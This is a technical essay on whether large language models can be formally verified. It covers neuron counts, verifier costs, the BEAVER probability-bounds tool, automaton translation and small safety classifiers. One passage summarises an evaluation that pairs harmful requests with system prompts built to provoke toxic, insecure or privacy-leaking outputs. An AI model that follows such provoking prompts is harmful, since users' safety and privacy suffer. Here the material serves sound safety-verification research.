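Feed-forward blocks treat each token separately, so the number of ReLUs is the number of layers times the hidden units per layer times the number of tokens. The table uses the models' published configurations. The earlier normal-distribution estimate gives an unstable share of 8% when each pre-activation can move by a tenth of its typical spread, and 1% is an optimistic alternative.

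| Model | Layers × hidden units | ReLUs per token | 1% unstable | 8% unstable | 1% unstable, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 12 × 3,072 | 36,864 | 370 | 2,900 | 37,000 |
| BERT-Large | 24 × 4,096 | 98,304 | 980 | 7,900 | 98,000 |
| Llama 7B | 32 × 11,008 | 352,256 | 3,500 | 28,000 | 350,000 |
| Falcon 7B | 32 × 18,176 | 581,632 | 5,800 | 47,000 | 580,000 |
| Mistral 7B, double ReLU | 32 × 28,672 | 917,504 | 9,200 | 73,000 | 920,000 |

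Complete verifiers can handle a few hundred unstable neurons. Only the smallest GPT-2 comes close to that number, and only if a single token varies. For a converted Llama 7B, a small model by current standards, to have 500 unstable neurons over a 100-token prompt, no more than one neuron in 70,000 could be unstable.

The number of tokens to count depends on which ones may change. In GPT-2, Llama and Falcon, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so if only the last token varies, the neurons at earlier tokens have fixed values and the "ReLUs per token" column applies. If the first token varies, the change can reach every later token through attention. In BERT, tokens attend in both directions, so any change can affect the whole text.

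### Memory and time for the bounds

A verifier has to compute bounds for all these neurons before it can split anything. Methods like CROWN write each neuron's lower and upper bounds as linear functions of an earlier layer. For one layer of Llama 7B at one token, that means two sets of up to 11,008 coefficients for each of 11,008 neurons. At four bytes per coefficient, this takes up to about 1 gigabyte of memory.

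With 100 varying tokens, there are a hundred times as many neurons and each has a hundred times as many coefficients, so the same step needs about 10 terabytes of memory. A verifier could save half of that by leaving out each neuron's coefficients for later tokens, which cannot affect it. The largest GPU that Ladner and colleagues offered competitors in 2026 had 24 gigabytes of memory, while Llama 7B's weights alone occupy 27 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. When Zhong and colleagues ran α-CROWN on a network with fewer ReLUs than Llama 7B has at a single token, it ran out of memory.

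Computing the bounds for a few thousand neurons at a time avoids the memory problem but takes longer. Each neuron needs a backward pass through the layers below it. On average the pass covers half the layers and half the tokens, so computing both bounds takes roughly 650 billion operations per neuron. With 35 million neurons, a GPU that performs 50 trillion operations per second would need about five days, not counting attention, to compute the bounds before starting the search.

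*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) brings to verification two techniques that developers use to train models too large for one GPU. Splitting the work over many GPUs makes each one's share manageable but doesn't reduce the total. Simple interval arithmetic would need only about 0.3 gigabytes of memory for the whole prompt, but its bounds would be useless after 32 layers of an ordinarily trained model.

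### Replacing the other operations too

Even with fewer neurons, a language model converted to ReLU would not be piecewise linear, because its attention, normalization and any gating would remain. A developer could try to replace those as well.

Normalization is the easiest part to remove. Somani started from a GPT-2-sized model that used LeakyReLU, and sparsemax in place of softmax, then removed all 25 layer normalizations by fine-tuning on 1.3 billion tokens. This raised the loss by only 0.009. The final loss was 3.21, against 3.13 for an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same data, and LeakyReLU accounted for practically none of the difference. These figures are the best evidence that a large model can adopt verification-friendly parts with little extra training and little increase in loss, although this model was trained with LeakyReLU from the start rather than converted to it.

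Somani found that the remaining products of queries and keys made direct encodings of even small parts of the model intractable. A developer could switch to the product-free attention of Zhang and Brannvall, but for Llama 7B and 100 tokens, that would add about two billion operations with a kink to the 35 million ReLUs. If the developer also replaced the gated blocks with ungated ones, the model would be piecewise linear and a complete verifier would be guaranteed to finish, but it would take too long to be practical.

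Somani instead replaced attention in the quotation-mark circuit with a short program that selects tokens by their identity and position. The resulting circuit consists of the embedding, the first feed-forward block, that program and the output layer. For a given prompt, the circuit reduces to ordinary arithmetic, so checking all 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds and required no search.

LeakyReLU made that arithmetic exact, but the check would probably have been feasible without it, because each neuron receives a single number and one can compute GELU at that number as precisely as the proof needs. The model can also reach the answer without the circuit. When Somani disabled the two attention heads originally selected for the task, the model still made 1,256 of the 1,280 decisions correctly. For the nearly identical task of closing brackets, the only circuit that matched the correct answers on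 every test prompt used all 144 attention heads.

A converted model comes close to being piecewise linear in one case, when only the last token varies. The keys and values of all earlier tokens are then constants, so most of the products in attention become linear. With sparsemax, ReLU and no normalization or gating, the only nonlinear products left are those of the last token with itself. A verifier is hardly needed here, though, because one can run the model on every possible last token, of which GPT-2 has 50,257.

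### What there is to prove about text

A complete verifier proves that a linear condition on the outputs holds for every point in a continuous input region. Neither linear output conditions nor continuous input regions suit text, and changing the activation function cannot remove this difficulty.

Text is a sequence of discrete tokens, and Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 10^45 sequences of ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all in the worst case. They conclude that verification is practical only for sets of inputs whose structure a formal rule can describe. A verifier that can read the weights is not bound by this limit, but it still needs such a description of the inputs.

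The usual workaround, which Liu and colleagues also used for BuFFeT, is to verify a region around the text's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent each token. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, with "good" at (1.0, 0.2) and "great" at (0.8, 0.6). The smallest box containing both also contains (0.9, 0.4). If no word has that embedding, a counterexample there is a false alarm, because no user could enter it. If "poor" is there, the property is false for the box even though it holds for both intended words.

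A smaller region avoids such points, but it may contain no word other than the original, in which case running the model once would show as much as the proof. Agarwal and colleagues raise a related objection to limiting how much a model's output can change when its embeddings change slightly. Distance between embeddings doesn't reliably reflect how much strings differ, and the limits weaken the sharp attention that transformers rely on.

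The output is just as hard to handle. A linear condition can require one token's score to stay above another's, which is enough when the task is to choose a quotation mark. But a harmful response consists of many tokens, and the model takes each chosen token as input before producing the next. Verifying a 50-token response this way would require 50 linked copies of the network, with a discrete choice between each copy and the next.

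Verification would also require a definition of "harmful". *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) states that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that no algorithm can decide in general whether code is secure. One could attach a classifier to the language model and verify the classifier's score, but the proof would be meaningful only to the extent that the classifier recognizes harm correctly.

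### Bounding the probability of a bad response

Wadhwa and colleagues fix the prompt, so they don't have to verify a region of inputs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and their tool, BEAVER, computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the total probability of the acceptable ones. A separate program, the oracle, classifies each response as acceptable or not. It can be anything from a text search to a trained classifier, as long as it always returns the same result for the same response.

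BEAVER builds a tree of partial responses and always continues with the most probable unresolved one. If that response is incomplete, one forward pass of the model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If it is complete, the oracle accepts or rejects it. The lower bound is the total probability of the responses accepted so far, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those rejected.

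For example, suppose the first token is "No" with probability 0.7 and "Yes" with probability 0.2, and many other tokens share the remaining 0.1. After "No", the model stops with probability 0.9, so the complete response "No" has probability 0.63. The oracle accepts it, and the lower bound rises from 0 to 0.63. After "Yes", the model stops with probability 0.8, so the complete response "Yes" has probability 0.16. The oracle rejects it, and the upper bound falls from 1 to 0.84. After three forward passes, the probability of an acceptable response must lie between 0.63 and 0.84.

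The bounds are valid no matter when the search stops. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other order of exploration needs fewer forward passes to resolve every partial response above a given probability. In this respect BEAVER resembles the branch-and-bound verifiers for ReLU networks, but it branches on tokens instead of neurons.

The evaluation of BEAVER used five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined a request from a safety benchmark with a system prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour. In the table, a prompt is "risky" if the probability of an acceptable response is provably below 90%, "safe" if it is provably at least 90%, and "open" if the bounds prove neither.

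| Model | Secure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. BEAVER processed 32 at a time and finished all 300 prompts of a task in under 25 minutes on one GPU, or two GPUs for the largest model. A simpler method that samples whole responses and adds up their probabilities also gives valid bounds, but on toxicity BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the forward passes.

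The third task tested whether models reveal email addresses from a leaked collection. For this task, Wadhwa and colleagues extended the result from single prompts to the whole set they had sampled from. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in that set are risky for each of the five models. This extension is statistical, but the bounds for each prompt are certain.

The guarantee covers only one prompt at a time, one way of sampling, and responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens. Longer responses are a serious problem because a response's probability falls as it gets longer. If every token had a probability of 0.9, a 32-token response would have a probability of about 3%, but a 500-token response would have a probability of about 10^−23. At the tolerance used for code and toxicity, 0.001, the search would stop after about 65 tokens without completing any response.

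*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also seeks guarantees about rare harmful outputs, and it treats verifying feed-forward and convolutional networks as a separate line of work. BEAVER uses only the probabilities that the model computes, so it doesn't depend on the activation function. Conversion could still reduce the computation in each forward pass. In experiments by Mirzadeh and colleagues, it cut the computation per token by 38% for Falcon and 27% for Llama. But checking the original model would take less than twice as much computation as checking the converted one.

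### Translating a transformer into an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose verifying a weighted automaton, which is simpler, in place of the language model. A weighted automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a finite number of states, and multiplies the weights of its moves. The result can represent the string's probability. Unlike transformers, weighted automata have established algorithms for comparing them and checking their properties.

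The translation has two steps. Softmax attention is a weighted average, so a recurrent network can compute it by reading the tokens in order and keeping a running average of the values and a running total of the weights. Agarwal and colleagues' formula for the last step divides by the total one time too many, but the equivalence holds without the extra division. The running average depends on the last token's query, so the calculation has to restart for each new token.

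The second step is to fill a large table with the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to a chosen length. If the table has a simple enough structure (a low rank), a standard factorization of it yields an automaton with few states. The automaton is exact up to that length if its number of states equals the table's rank. Otherwise, its error is at most a known factor times the error of the factorization.

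The size of the table makes this impractical for real models. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the table has about a billion entries if beginnings and endings are at most one token long, and about 10^18 if they are at most two. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and have not tried the method on a real transformer. The theory covers a single attention layer with no feed-forward block, so there is no activation function to convert.

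They also describe a test of whether a model's responses follow nearly the same distribution as a given automaton. The test needs only samples, so in principle it would work for models whose weights are secret. Its conclusion is statistical, and the number of samples it needs grows almost as fast as the number of possible strings.

### Where conversion could still help

Conversion is more promising for small networks that work alongside a language model or form part of one. The competition's safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, contains two networks of the first kind, both classifiers with 30 inputs, a single layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs. One detects users asking whether they are talking to a machine, which European law requires chatbots to disclose, and the other detects medical queries. A separate transformer, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into an embedding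 to supply the classifiers' inputs.

Each input region in the benchmark is the smallest box containing the embeddings of all the variants of a sentence. The variants come from changing characters and words in the sentence and from having a language model rephrase it. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The benchmark has 1,080 such properties, each with a time limit of 20 seconds.

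Verifiers handle the safeNLP instances well. α,β-CROWN left 209 of the competition's 3,373 main-track instances unsettled, and at least 113 of those belonged to four image benchmarks: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, CORA and Challenging Certified Training. That leaves at most 96 from safeNLP, so α,β-CROWN must have settled at least 984 of the safeNLP instances, or 91%. Each has at most 128 unstable neurons, which is few enough for a complete verifier to handle.

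The proofs do not cover Sentence-BERT. A new rephrasing might have an embedding outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The box also contains many points that do not correspond to sentences, since the designers built each box from a limited set of variants and a box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners. Still, the designers suggest using verified classifiers to screen the inputs of larger systems. A developer whose screening classifier uses GELU could easily convert it to ReLU, though training a new one with ReLU would be about as easy.

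A single feed-forward block from a converted model is another candidate. Falcon's block is piecewise linear, with 4,544 inputs and 18,176 ReLUs. Because it has only one hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of every pre-activation. If normalization has scaled the inputs to a typical size of 1 and each may change by up to 0.001, the earlier estimate for first layers, combined with Falcon's high share of negative pre-activations, gives about 200 unstable neurons. For changes of up to 0.01, it gives about 2,300. A complete verifier might therefore be able to prove or disprove properties of one block when the input changes are very small. Finding a property worth proving is harder, because a block's inputs and outputs are internal quantities with no obvious meaning, and a proof about one block establishes little about the other 31.

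Complete verifiers can also handle very small transformers. Somani verified circuits from a model that chooses closing quotation marks and brackets, with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Each task has only 128 possible inputs, so running the model on all of them would show which token it picks for each. The solver added a proof that these choices stay the same under small continuous changes inside the model.

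Normalization mattered more than the activation function in those experiments. Somani trained two similar models, one with a piecewise-linear substitute for layer normalization and one with no normalization. For half of the inputs, the verifier could not determine whether the first model was robust even to changes of 0.001, because such changes might move a value from one linear piece of the substitute to another. It proved the second model robust to changes ten times as large on every input.
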